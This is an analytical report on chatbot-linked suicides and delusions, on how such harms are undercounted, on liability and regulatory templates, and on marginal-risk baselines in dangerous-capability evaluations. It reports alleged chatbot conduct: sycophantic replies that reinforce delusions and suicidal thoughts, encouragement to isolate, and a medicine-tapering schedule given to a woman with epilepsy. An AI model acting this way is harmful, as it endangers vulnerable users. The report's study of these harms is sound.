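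A harm enters one of these databases only if somebody detects it, attributes it to AI, records it and reports it, and the database then picks up the report and accepts it as relevant. Differences at each step compound. If a teenager's death has a 90 percent chance of passing each of the six steps, it has a 53 percent chance of being included. If an adult's slow withdrawal from friends has a 50 percent chance at each step, its chance of being included is under 2 percent.

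In *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, Chung, Bernier and Hudon examined 71 news articles about 36 cases. Among articles with a known outcome, 19 of 21 about minors described a death, compared with 17 of 35 about adults aged 18 to 64. Minors therefore account for about half of the articles describing a death, although adults account for the great majority of suicides overall. These figures count articles rather than cases, so a few heavily covered cases could explain much of the pattern. Only 4 of the 71 articles mentioned explanations other than the chatbot.

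Teenagers may be at greater risk from chatbots, and we can't rule that out from news reports alone. But cases collected in other ways can look different. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 reports submitted to a support group for people harmed by chatbots. The median age was 35, more than half of the reports described delusional beliefs, and four described a suicide. This sample isn't representative either, since people chose to report, but it suggests that someone who relied on the news would overestimate how often the harm is a young person's death.

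Much of what happens never reaches either kind of record. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) estimated that about 8.2 million young Americans used chatbots for mental health advice in 2025, and 63 percent of those surveyed had told nobody. The family of someone who comes to harm may not know there is a conversation to look for, and other people are unlikely to hear about it when a chatbot helps someone through a bad night.

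### The missing count of people helped

Altman told Carlson that he hears all day about "lives that were saved" by ChatGPT, but there is no count of these to compare with the deaths. The closest evidence is users' own reports. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) questioned 202 adults who had recently struggled with their mental health and turned to AI for emotional support. Staying safe from suicidal or self-harm urges was a very important goal for 107 of them, and 65 of those 107 said AI helped them achieve it often or almost every time.

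In the same survey, 54 percent of participants said a chatbot had normalised harmful behaviour, discouraged them from talking to other people or reinforced an unfounded belief. The figure was 67 percent among those with active suicidal thoughts and 44 percent among the rest. The difference doesn't show that the chatbots made anyone suicidal, because people in greater distress may have had different conversations.

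We can't convert 65 people out of 107 into a number of lives saved. Everyone in the survey had used AI for support, so there was no comparison group, and people who had died could not take part. Users may also be poor judges of what helps them. The RAND researchers warned that young people's favourable ratings may reflect chatbots' tendency to flatter (HealthDay, 2026). Zuromski and colleagues worry that someone could delay seeking better help because a chatbot feels helpful.

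Suppose that 100 people in a group of suicidal users would die without a chatbot. The chatbot prevents 20 of these deaths and causes 10 others, so 90 people die. All 90 have chat histories that a reporter or lawyer could find, including the 80 who would have died anyway. The 20 people who survived because of the chatbot leave no comparable record. The public tally of deaths linked to the chatbot could therefore reach 90, even though the chatbot reduced the number of deaths by 10.

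If the numbers were reversed, with 10 deaths prevented and 20 caused, 110 people would die, and the individual chat histories might look much the same. Even in the first case, the company couldn't excuse the 10 deaths its product caused by pointing to the 20 it prevented. If it had fixed the responses that led to those deaths without losing the benefits, only 80 people would have died. The product saved 10 lives compared with having no chatbot, but it led to 10 more deaths than a version the company could have built. A family suing over one of the deaths it caused would use the second comparison.

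## Should chatbots be treated like consumer products, social media or medicines?

To make that comparison in court, the family must first persuade a judge that a chatbot, like a ladder or a car, can legally have a defective design. Courts have traditionally treated services and ideas differently, so lawyers argue over whether a chatbot is a product before a jury hears evidence about the death.

Each answer brings a regulatory template, meaning the rules and burden of proof that already apply to that category. When nobody has measured a harm well, the burden of proof can matter more than the evidence. Without good evidence either way, a company can sell a chatbot if the rules allow sales until somebody proves it dangerous, but not if the company must first prove it safe. The table gives a simplified picture of American practice.

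| Treated as | Default | When evidence is needed | Remedy | How the harm compares with a chatbot's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer product | Companies can sell it without approval | After an injury, mainly from the injured person | Damages, recall | Bad design can hurt users of both, but a chatbot does so through words |
| Social media | Companies can run it freely and are mostly not liable for users' posts | After harm, from whoever sues | Damages, settlements, age limits | Both can encourage compulsive use, but a chatbot writes its own replies |
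| Medicine or medical device | Companies need approval first | Before sale, from the maker, with monitoring afterwards | Refusal, recall | Both can help some people and harm others, but a pill's contents stay the same |
| Tobacco or gambling | Adults can buy it, within limits | After long use, from researchers and people who sue | Warnings, age and advertising limits, payouts | Some users struggle to stop, but every cigarette is harmful |

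### Is a chatbot a product?

Under strict liability, someone hurt by a product has to show that it was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the company was careless. Strict liability generally doesn't cover services, so companies prefer to call their chatbots services.

A federal court in Florida gave an early answer in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (May 2025). A mother had sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a "Product"?* (2025) explains that the court treated the app as a product to the extent that the alleged defect was in its design rather than in the ideas it expressed. The ruling let her claims continue, but it didn't establish that the app was defective or had caused the death, because at that stage a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true.

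No higher court has reviewed that decision. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) notes that the judge refused a request for an early appeal. The parties announced a settlement in January 2026, according to the case tracker swspeech.pages.dev.

A chatbot's design is hard to separate from the ideas it expresses. A missing age check is part of the design, while a sentence encouraging someone to die looks more like expression. Training a chatbot to agree with its users is also a design choice, but it can hurt them only through the sentences the chatbot produces.

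OpenAI faces a larger group of cases, twelve of which a San Francisco court coordinated in February 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes the plaintiffs' lawyers' summary of eight of them. Five of those eight concern deaths, of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. According to the National Law Review, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI rushed ChatGPT to market without adequate testing and that its "sycophantic design", meaning its tendency to flatter and agree with users, reinforced delusions and suicidal thoughts. The 23-year-old, Zane Shamblin, died after what his parents describe as a four-hour conversation with ChatGPT. McGuireWoods (2025) reports that they blame a defective design that encouraged him to isolate himself.

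By mid-October 2026 the San Francisco court had apparently not ruled on whether ChatGPT is a product. A federal suit over the Connecticut murder-suicide can also go ahead, but Courthouse News reports that the judge decided only that it need not wait for related state cases. OpenAI has asked another federal court to dismiss claims over a mass shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company argues it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone.

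Even if the plaintiffs win the argument about products, they still have to prove causation, usually by showing that the chatbot more likely than not caused the death. In the invented group of suicidal users in which a chatbot prevented 20 deaths and caused 10, 90 people died. Without further evidence, the chance that the chatbot caused any one of those deaths is 10 in 90, or 11 percent. If it had prevented 10 and caused 20, the chance would be 20 in 110, or 18 percent. Both figures are below 50 percent, so on statistics alone every family would lose, including those whose relatives would have lived without the chatbot. A transcript may convince a jury that the chatbot caused a particular death, though both sides can often quote from the same transcript, as they did in Adam Raine's case.

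### What the social media trials found

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a young woman known as K.G.M., who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. According to the Associated Press article *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), the jury determined that Meta had designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being. The award was $6 million, a small sum for such companies, but thousands of similar suits are pending in California, and a thousand awards of that size would cost $6 billion.

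The jury found the companies negligent, but that did not settle whether a social media feature is a product, because a company can also be negligent in providing a service. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* argues that California courts should say it is a product, but describes the question as still open.

Meta had also relied on Section 230, an American law that protects online services from liability for what their users post. Kuhl (2026), the Los Angeles judge in the case, sent K.G.M.'s claims to trial in *Minute Order*, writing that Meta was largely repeating arguments she had already rejected. In June she refused to overturn the verdict. Meta appealed in July, and the law firm Boies Schiller Flexner warns in *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation* that the law will stay unsettled until appeal courts rule. The firm also expects that courts may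 treat chatbots differently. A teenager on Instagram mostly sees what other people have posted, whereas ChatGPT composes its own replies, so it seems harder for OpenAI to blame a third party for them.

State governments are already treating chatbots like social media. Meta reached a settlement with state attorneys general in August 2026, and on 14 October eight states sued OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) observe in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that many of the accusations resemble those against Meta.

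In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, objects to age checks for all users, bans for minors, and laws based on "addiction". Its most convincing point is that one Senate bill aimed at companion chatbots was worded so broadly that it would have covered ChatGPT, Siri and Amazon's Echo. A later version of the bill divided chatbots into tiers. Age checks would also require adults to give up some privacy, and teenagers may lose a private place to ask about their health or sexuality. ITIF would rather give parents better controls and require chatbots to refer suicidal children to crisis services.

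ITIF's defence of sycophancy is weaker, because people can prefer something that harms them. ITIF cites a study in *Science* which found that people prefer sycophantic models even when the advice is bad, and concludes that removing the flattery would remove much of what attracts users. The study is apparently the one whose title reports that sycophantic AI "promotes dependence", which is a reason to worry about that preference.

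### Approval before sale

In *From Bans to Recalls*, a policy brief for the American think tank Brookings, Bernstein (2026) argues for regulating companion chatbots much as the United States regulates medicines. Before launching a chatbot, a company would have to show that the chatbot stays within guardrails, does not foster excessive use and does not displace human relationships.

Software counts as a medical device only if its maker intends a medical use. Bernstein would consider its impact on health instead, so a companion chatbot could need approval even if nobody sold it as a treatment. This would close a loophole, but many things affect health without being medical, such as a streaming service that keeps teenagers up until 3 a.m. A test based on impact therefore needs a threshold, which means deciding how much harm is tolerable.

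Bernstein considers recall the most urgent tool because many companion bots are already in use. Most recalls are voluntary, but she argues that companies cooperate because a regulator could force them to. A chatbot company could recall a bot through a remote software update, as carmakers do with connected cars. She would also make companies report harms and changes in how people use their bots, and require app stores to remove products that break the rules.

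Bernstein describes the proposed GUARD Act, which would bar minors from companion bots, as a recall and not a ban, because a company could redesign its product and bring it back. This is only partly convincing. The Act may be sensible policy, but it is closer to an age limit than to a recall. NHTSA examined hundreds of crashes before it concluded that Autopilot had a particular defect, whereas the GUARD Act would cover every companion bot without a finding about any of them. A bot could return for minors only if it stopped simulating companionship.

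Recalling a chatbot can also hurt the people who depend on it. Bernstein mentions adults in intimate relationships with AI companions who were very distressed when a new version changed their companion's personality. She takes this as a reason to act before more people become attached. It is also a reason to withdraw features gradually when it is safe to do so.

### Is ChatGPT Health already a medical device?

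In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which uses people's medical records to help them understand test results and prepare for appointments. OpenAI says the product is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, an article from Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center by one of its student fellows and a Harvard law student, argues that the FDA should regulate ChatGPT Health anyway.

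The students' argument relies on existing law, which covers articles intended for use in diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The FDA can judge a company's intent by the product's design and what the company knows about actual use, as well as by its marketing. People will predictably ask ChatGPT Health about a lingering cough or a blemish. The students reason that if OpenAI has not built the product to prevent this, diagnosis is part of its intended use.

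The last step goes too far, because failing to prevent a use is different from intending it. By the same reasoning, a search engine would be a medical device. The students' contrast between ChatGPT Health and older websites such as WebMD is a stronger argument. A web page about coughs is the same for every reader, but ChatGPT Health applies medical knowledge to one person's records, which is closer to what a doctor does.

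Even if they are right, the argument covers a product that OpenAI sells for health purposes, and it would not clearly apply to ordinary ChatGPT, which people also ask for medical advice. In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI over her death. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports their allegation that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive, and was in effect practising medicine without a licence.

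### Tobacco and gambling

Lawyers and journalists often compare the chatbot suits to the tobacco litigation. *If AI Is Addictive, Where Does The Responsibility Lie* (Claims Journal, 2026), by a researcher who studies AI addiction, explains why. Tobacco companies knew that smoking was addictive and harmful but denied it in public, and long litigation eventually led to large payouts and changes such as graphic warning labels. The comparison therefore raises the questions of what AI companies know about compulsive use and whether they profit from it. The researcher acknowledges that generative AI is not formally recognized as addictive and that the science is unsettled.

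ITIF answers that research has established the harm from cigarettes beyond dispute, and that no comparable evidence exists for chatbots. It adds that all cigarettes contain the same dangerous chemicals, whereas chatbots differ. Both points are fair, but if chatbots differ so much, regulators have a reason to test each one, which is closer to Bernstein's proposal than to ITIF's.

Bernstein makes her own tobacco comparison, writing that a lack of social connection affects health about as much as smoking fifteen cigarettes a day. That figure describes the harm of isolation, so we would need to know how much isolation chatbots cause before applying it to them. She cites research that found some advantages from moderate use but more loneliness after heavy, long-term use.

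Gambling is a better comparison for some features. A slot machine keeps people playing partly by paying out at unpredictable times, and a companion app can offer rewards in the same way. Colorado's HB 1263 prohibits such unpredictable rewards. Even ITIF, which rejects talk of addiction, accepts that such features can exploit children, though it would leave the controls to parents.

### Two ways to be wrong

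A regulator waiting for proof risks allowing harm if companies can sell chatbots in the meantime, and losing benefits if they need approval first. In a simple model of this choice, let q be the probability that a chatbot does more harm than good, H the net number of people it would harm each year if so, and B the net number it would protect each year if not.

expected cost of selling first = q × H × years until withdrawal

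expected cost of approval first = (1 − q) × B × years until approval

Suppose a new companion bot has a 20 percent chance of harming 50 people a year on balance, and an 80 percent chance of protecting 20. These numbers are invented, but we can take the approval time from real practice. Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* (2025) puts the time to reach the market at about nine years for drugs and seven for medical devices.

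| Policy | Expected number of people harmed or left unprotected |
|---|---|
| Approval first, taking 7 years | 112 |
| Approval first, taking 1 year | 16 |
| Sale first, with withdrawal after 12 years if harmful | 120 |
| Sale first, with withdrawal after 3 years if harmful | 30 |
| Sale first, with withdrawal after 3 months if harmful | 2.5 |

In this example, the speed of each process matters more than which policy the regulator chooses. Fast recalls reduce the need for approval, and fast approval delays the product's benefits only briefly. The model assumes that both processes eventually reach the right answer, the product stays the same, and harm to one person counts the same as a missed benefit to another.

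The analogies also differ in the benefit they lead people to expect. For cigarettes the benefit is close to zero, so people would lose almost nothing from a delay, and even a small chance of harm would justify waiting. Nobody who compares chatbots to tobacco has shown that chatbots have so little benefit. ITIF points out that shortages of mental health professionals affect more than 122 million Americans, and that a chatbot is available at night. In a footnote, Bernstein cites a study of students in which 3 percent said that the companion app Replika had halted their suicidal thoughts. These self-reports don't prove that Replika was the cause, but if they were even partly accurate, a long delay could lead to deaths.

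Supporters of approval often cite social media as the opposite mistake. The 2025 Brookings commentary argues that the United States ignored the effects of screens on children for over a decade. If social media did cause serious harm, that delay was very damaging. But Bernstein acknowledges that scientists are still debating the evidence, so the example can't establish how dangerous it is to wait.

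A strict approval system might also demand evidence about suicide risk that no ordinary trial could provide, because suicide is so rare. But the trial that paid a few hundred people to give up AI found effects on loneliness and social contact. Before launch, regulators could therefore reasonably require evidence on dependence and displaced friendships, and tests of how a bot responds in a crisis. They would have to look for an effect on suicide after release, as they do with rare side effects of medicines.

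Product liability suits don't delay a product's launch, but they are slow to produce answers. ChatGPT launched at the end of 2022, Adam Raine's parents sued in August 2025, and their case was still awaiting trial more than a year later. The threat of a verdict can change a company's behaviour sooner. OpenAI announced better responses to suicidal users two months after the Raines sued, although the timing alone doesn't show that the suit was the reason.

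### What none of the four categories captures

A seven-year approval process that began when ChatGPT was launched would end in late 2029, by which time the version under review would be long out of date. Bernstein proposes to handle such changes by continuing to monitor chatbots after approval. But regulators also approve a drug for particular conditions at particular doses, and a general-purpose chatbot has no fixed use.

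Users also help produce a chatbot's output. Unlike buyers of the same drug, who receive identical pills, two people using the same chatbot may receive opposite advice because they described their problems differently. An investigator can't buy another copy of a faulty reply to inspect, and may not get the same reply by typing the same question again.

Unlike a ladder or a cigarette, a chatbot can also detect signs that something is wrong, as a therapist or teacher can. Utah requires the makers of mental health chatbots to test that a user faces no greater risk than a patient of a licensed therapist. That is a good benchmark for a bot that replaces therapy, but a poor one for a bot whose users would otherwise talk to nobody. A general-purpose chatbot may not present itself as a therapist, yet a teenager can ask it about algebra and mention suicide to it an hour later.

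This makes it hard to put the whole system in one category. Regulators can instead apply different rules to different functions, such as medical device rules for a service that interprets health records and limits on unpredictable rewards for a companion character. ITIF and Bernstein both exclude customer service bots from their concerns, so they already agree that "chatbot" is too broad a category for one set of rules. Splitting the rules by function works less well when one conversation moves between functions, so basic crisis safeguards would have to cover all of them.

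Chatbots also leave an unusually complete record of their use. A tobacco company had no record of its customers smoking, but a chatbot company often holds the conversation that preceded a death, along with millions of similar ones that ended safely. The families and regulators who have to prove harm can't collect this data themselves, which is a strong reason to make companies disclose data even while the dispute over approval continues. Reporting only totals would avoid some of the privacy problems that ITIF raises about sharing children's chat logs.

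California's SB 243 requires companies that run companion chatbots to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. But that count has no denominator, so if it doubled, the reason could be more users, more distress among the same users, or software that had become better at detecting it. Companies could make the figure far more useful by also reporting how many conversations they checked, how many showed signs of suicidal thinking, and how often each version of the model responded badly.

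## What baseline should evaluators of dangerous capabilities use?

Chat logs are of little use for harms that have not happened yet, such as a biological attack planned with an AI model's help. Developers test for these dangers with dangerous-capability evaluations, which check whether a model could help someone do serious damage. Most developers' safety frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, on cyberattacks, and on AI systems that act autonomously, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A test score is hard to interpret without a comparison. If a novice with a model answers 70 percent of laboratory questions correctly, evaluators need to know how many she would have answered correctly with a search engine instead.

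Marginal risk is the risk an AI system adds to what people could already do with existing tools. A model that repeats instructions already available in a textbook, for example, adds little. The idea became prominent in 2024 during a dispute over open-weight models, which anyone can download and the developer can't take back. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argued for comparing these models with existing technology such as web search, and found too little research to say how much risk they added. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes the same argument and criticizes most evaluations for still not measuring models systematically against such baselines.

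In early 2024, "existing tools" could mean roughly the internet. By late 2026, they include dozens of capable models, so evaluators who agree to measure marginal risk can still disagree about which baseline to use.

### Twelve small steps

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that when people have only search engines and textbooks, there is a 1 percent chance each year that someone carries out a certain kind of attack. Two companies then take turns releasing models, and each release raises the yearly chance by 15 percent of its current level. Both companies consider any rise below 20 percent too small to matter.

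| Release | Chance of an attack per year | Added by this release | Multiple of the original risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00% | – | 1.0 |
| 1st | 1.15% | 0.15 points | 1.2 |
| 4th | 1.75% | 0.23 points | 1.7 |
| 8th | 3.06% | 0.40 points | 3.1 |
| 12th | 5.35% | 0.70 points | 5.4 |

Each company compares its new model with its rival's latest, so every release passes, even though each makes an attack 15 percent more likely than the one before. After n releases the risk is 1.15^n times the original, so it doubles about every five releases and is more than five times the original after twelve. To keep twelve releases from more than doubling the risk, the companies would have to reject any model that raised it by more than about 6 percent over the previous release.

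The eighth release gets a different verdict from each baseline:

| Baseline | Verdict on the eighth release |
|---|---|
| Search engines and textbooks | Three times the risk |
| The same company's earlier model (the sixth release) | 32% more risk, so it fails the 20% test |
| The rival's released model (the seventh) | 15% more risk, so it passes |
| A fixed limit of 3% a year | Just over the limit |

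Comparing a model with search engines and textbooks measures how much AI has added altogether. This baseline is fairly stable, although search engines now put AI-written answers above their results, so an evaluator who wants a baseline without AI has to block those answers. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, sets its baseline by date for one kind of weapon. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) asks whether a well-resourced team could use a model to do work that would "otherwise" require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. According to a footnote, "otherwise" means, for example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

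Comparing a model with its predecessor takes little effort and is a sensible way to decide when to repeat a test. But any mistake in the assessment of the old model carries over to the new one. If evaluators wrongly judged the sixth release safe, they will also pass a seventh that is just as dangerous.

The rival's model is the counterfactual baseline for a single decision. If the company withholds the eighth release, the risk stays at 2.66 percent instead of rising to 3.06 percent, a difference that a comparison with 2023 would not show. Judging whether 3.06 percent is tolerable requires a separate standard. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers are inconsistent about whether their baseline includes other AI models, and warned that each model could look safe while the total risk became unacceptable.

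A fixed limit on total risk doesn't drift. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos et al., 2025) proposes categories of expected harm, with the response to each decided in advance. But nobody can measure a 3 percent yearly chance of an attack that has never happened. For this reason, *MARIA* (2025), which deals with AI systems that replace an existing process, recommends estimating only the difference in risk between the system and that process. A limit on total risk also doesn't determine who should stop. In the example, the eighth release breaches the limit, but the seven earlier releases, which came from both companies, had already used up most of it.

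Companies can also change limits they set for themselves. *Silent Revision* (2026), which compares successive versions of developers' frameworks, records that xAI once required its models' dishonesty rate to stay below 50% on a test called MASK. A later version replaced that number with general criteria for acceptable risk. The old limit was very lenient, but outsiders could check it.

It would be better to report two comparisons for every release. Comparing it with a baseline from a fixed early date helps evaluators judge whether the accumulated risk is tolerable, and comparing it with the models already available helps them judge what the release would change.

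### When a rival has already released a similar model

In April 2025, OpenAI added a section on marginal risk to its *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for severe dangers. OpenAI wrote that if a rival releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, "we could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require." *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the company would first have to confirm that the risk landscape had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the update singled out this clause. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, after its model Astra came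 close to the highest threshold for cyberattacks.

Anthropic had a similar clause until it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing its models' risk to an acceptable absolute level regardless of what other developers did. It now separates the precautions it will take alone from those it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it cannot promise to follow unilaterally. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

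Anthropic's policy, in force since July 2026, sets conditions on this reasoning. If the company believes the industry's overall risk is high and still goes ahead, partly on grounds of marginal risk, it must describe how its models and safeguards compare with rivals' and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve. The company also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) welcomed the coverage of both kinds of risk in Anthropic's August 2026 assessment, but noted that the trust had not used its power to request an outside review.

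*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published frameworks referred in some way to competitors' models in October 2025. The paper accepts marginal risk as a generally sensible idea but objects to using competitors' models as the baseline. It argues that an aviation company would hardly persuade a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

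Their objection is partly practical, because a company can't see most of a rival's safeguards and has trouble judging even its own model's capabilities. In 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections while it was still working out whether the model needed them.

Lowering safeguards to match a rival's may still increase the total risk. Someone planning an attack might not know that the rival's model is more helpful, or might be unable to run it. He might also get further with two models than with either alone. For accidents, the total harm depends on the number of users. Suppose a model with weak safeguards harms one user in a million and a model with strong safeguards harms none. If a company with 90 million users lowers its safeguards to match a rival with 10 million, the number of people harmed rises from 10 to 100, though no individual user faces more risk than the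 rival's customers already did.

*Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares AI developers to a badly run laboratory with a 1 percent chance each month of starting a pandemic. The arithmetic here is instructive. If each of k other developers independently has the same chance p of causing a disaster, then one more developer adds

p × (1 − p)^k

If ten laboratories each have a 1 percent chance of causing disaster, the tenth adds 0.91 percentage points to the total risk. That is nearly the whole of its own risk, so the existence of the others is almost no excuse. A reply in the comments on *Marginal risk is BS* gives the example of three developers at 80 percent each. The third adds only 3.2 points, because the other two have already made disaster 96 percent likely. The appeal to marginal risk is therefore strongest when the risk from other developers is highest.

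The marginal risk from each contributor to a harm can be zero. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause his cancer. Removing any one mine would not have prevented his illness, yet courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable. Meta's 2025 framework has the same difficulty, since a model reaches its critical threshold only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". If two models could each enable the same attack, a literal reading of the framework would place both below the threshold.

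The defence of these clauses is sound for a single decision when the rival's model is easy to get and the comparison is accurate. It is weak as a standing rule because the least careful developer then sets the baseline for all the others. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this by also committing the company to strengthen its safeguards to match rivals' in some circumstances. If Anthropic had strong evidence that every relevant competitor had contained the risk, it would delay development of its most capable models until its safeguards matched theirs.

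### Who is in the control group?

Evaluators often measure marginal risk with an uplift study. They give some novices an AI model, give others a different set of tools, and compare how many in each group complete a task. The second set of tools is the baseline, and the choice of baseline largely determines the result. In the invented figures below, 40 percent of novices succeed with the new model.

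| The control group has | Control group's success | Apparent uplift | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 5% | 8 times | about 22 |
| The internet without AI | 20% | 2 times | about 80 |
| A 2023 chatbot | 30% | 1.3 times | about 350 |
| Last year's model | 38% | 1.05 times | about 9,300 |

The last column shows roughly how many people each group needs for an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result. Few studies of this kind have more than a couple of hundred participants, so a study that gives the control group last year's model will nearly always find "no significant difference". It would find this for each model in a series that took novices from 20 percent to 40 percent, so the drifting baseline would hide the total increase even if each study looked careful.

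Two studies from 2026 used the internet without AI as their control. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with or without large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the whole series of tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). These numbers are too small to reveal even a doubling of the completion rate. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

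*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on biology problems they could solve at a computer. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and on three of four tests they beat experts who had no AI. The control groups in this study and the laboratory trial were alike, so the difference in results has more to do with the tasks. Getting an experiment to work by hand takes practice and equipment that answering questions on a screen does not. A developer who cites only the laboratory trial, or a critic who cites only the computer tasks, would be selecting the evidence that favors their side.

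Both results also apply only to the models available at the time. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, so it didn't measure how much help a novice would get from the much stronger models of late 2026. Repeating the trial with newer models and the same control group would be more informative than a new trial that uses last year's model as the baseline, because evaluators could then put both results on the same scale.

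### Limits borrowed from aircraft and reactors

Instead of arguing about baselines, a developer could adopt a limit from an industry with a long safety record. The most popular candidate is aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing with 95 percent confidence that a system meets this limit would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years for a single machine. A million copies of a software system running at once could accumulate those hours in about four months, but the hours would count only if the copies faced realistic conditions throughout and someone noticed every failure.

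Aircraft makers show that they meet the limit by calculating from the failure rates of the parts, not by flying for three billion hours. If three independent computers each fail once in 1,000 hours, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Three copies of one AI model would be a poor substitute, because an input that causes one to fail will probably cause the others to fail too. Even models from different companies may have learned the same mistakes from similar data.

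Aviation also relies on strict rules for writing and checking software. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) repeats a 2011 observation that no commercial aircraft had crashed because of a failure in software certified under these rules. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 complicate this record, because the flight-control software largely did what its specification required, but the specification was dangerous. Large AI models don't even have a complete specification for engineers to check.

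The American nuclear regulator's benchmark for serious damage to a reactor core is one accident in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. A fleet of 400 reactors that just met this benchmark would have such an accident every 25 years on average. Showing from experience that reactors meet it would take 30,000 reactor-years without an accident of this kind, which is more than the world's commercial reactors have accumulated. Their record also already includes Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. Engineers therefore estimate the risk by working through the ways pumps, valves and operators could fail together. They understand the physics of a reactor well enough to list most of these combinations, but AI developers can't yet make such a list for a model.

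The same regulator aims to keep the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident, for people who live near a plant, to no more than 0.1 percent of their risk of death from all other accidents, or roughly one in two million a year. This is also a marginal standard, but its baseline is everyday accident risk, so a rival's badly run reactor hardly affects it. European transport regulators have a looser principle, known by its French initials GAMAB, which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art. That baseline also changes over time, but it becomes safer as the technology improves.

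### Per query, per hour or per year

A limit of "one in a billion" needs a unit. Suppose a chatbot answers five billion queries a day, each taking a minute of someone's time.

| One catastrophe in a billion | Catastrophes it would allow | Failure-free record needed |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 5 a day | 3 billion queries, or 14 hours of service |
| Hours of use | 30 a year | 3 billion hours, or 36 days of service |
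| Years of the whole service | 1 in a billion years | 3 billion years |

The loosest version is the easiest to prove, which gives a company a reason to prefer it. If a regulator instead worked back from a tolerable rate of one catastrophe in 10,000 years for the whole service, the limit would be about one in 18,000 trillion queries. Stating the limit per query doesn't make the evidence easier to collect, because proving it would still take 30,000 years of service at the same volume.

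A record without failures is also less reassuring for chatbot misuse than for plane crashes. A crash is apparent immediately, but a person who gets help from a chatbot may not act until the following year, and investigators may never learn that he used it.

### Certifying an AI system by sampling

Levy and Perl propose a way to apply aviation's practice to AI. A public authority would first set an acceptable failure rate and the range of conditions it covers. The developer would then have to show by statistical sampling that the system stays within that limit. This separates the value judgment from the measurement, and it requires the authority to state the limit publicly before anyone sees the results. Outsiders could repeat the test without access to the model's internals.

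Levy and Perl use the example of a car's emergency braking system that must recognise pedestrians. The tester starts with a picture that the system classifies correctly and makes many slightly altered copies, for instance with glare or a scratched lens. For each copy, the tester records the system's confidence in the wrong answer it scores highest. The tester then fits a normal curve to those scores to estimate the chance that a wrong answer would beat the correct one. The tester repeats this for many pictures, averages the results, and adds a margin of error using Hoeffding's inequality. Levy and Perl describe the procedure as a proof of concept and have not certified a real braking system with it.

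They apply aviation's limit of one in a billion, and say the developer can calculate the required sample in advance, but give no figure. For a margin t and a permitted error probability α, the inequality requires

n = ln(1/α) ÷ (2t²)

For 99 percent confidence and a margin of one in a billion, the test would need about 2.3 billion billion pictures, even if the average failure rate in the sample were zero. At a million pictures a second, it would take about 73,000 years. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is very conservative. Simply counting independent trials without a failure would require only about 4.6 billion trials.

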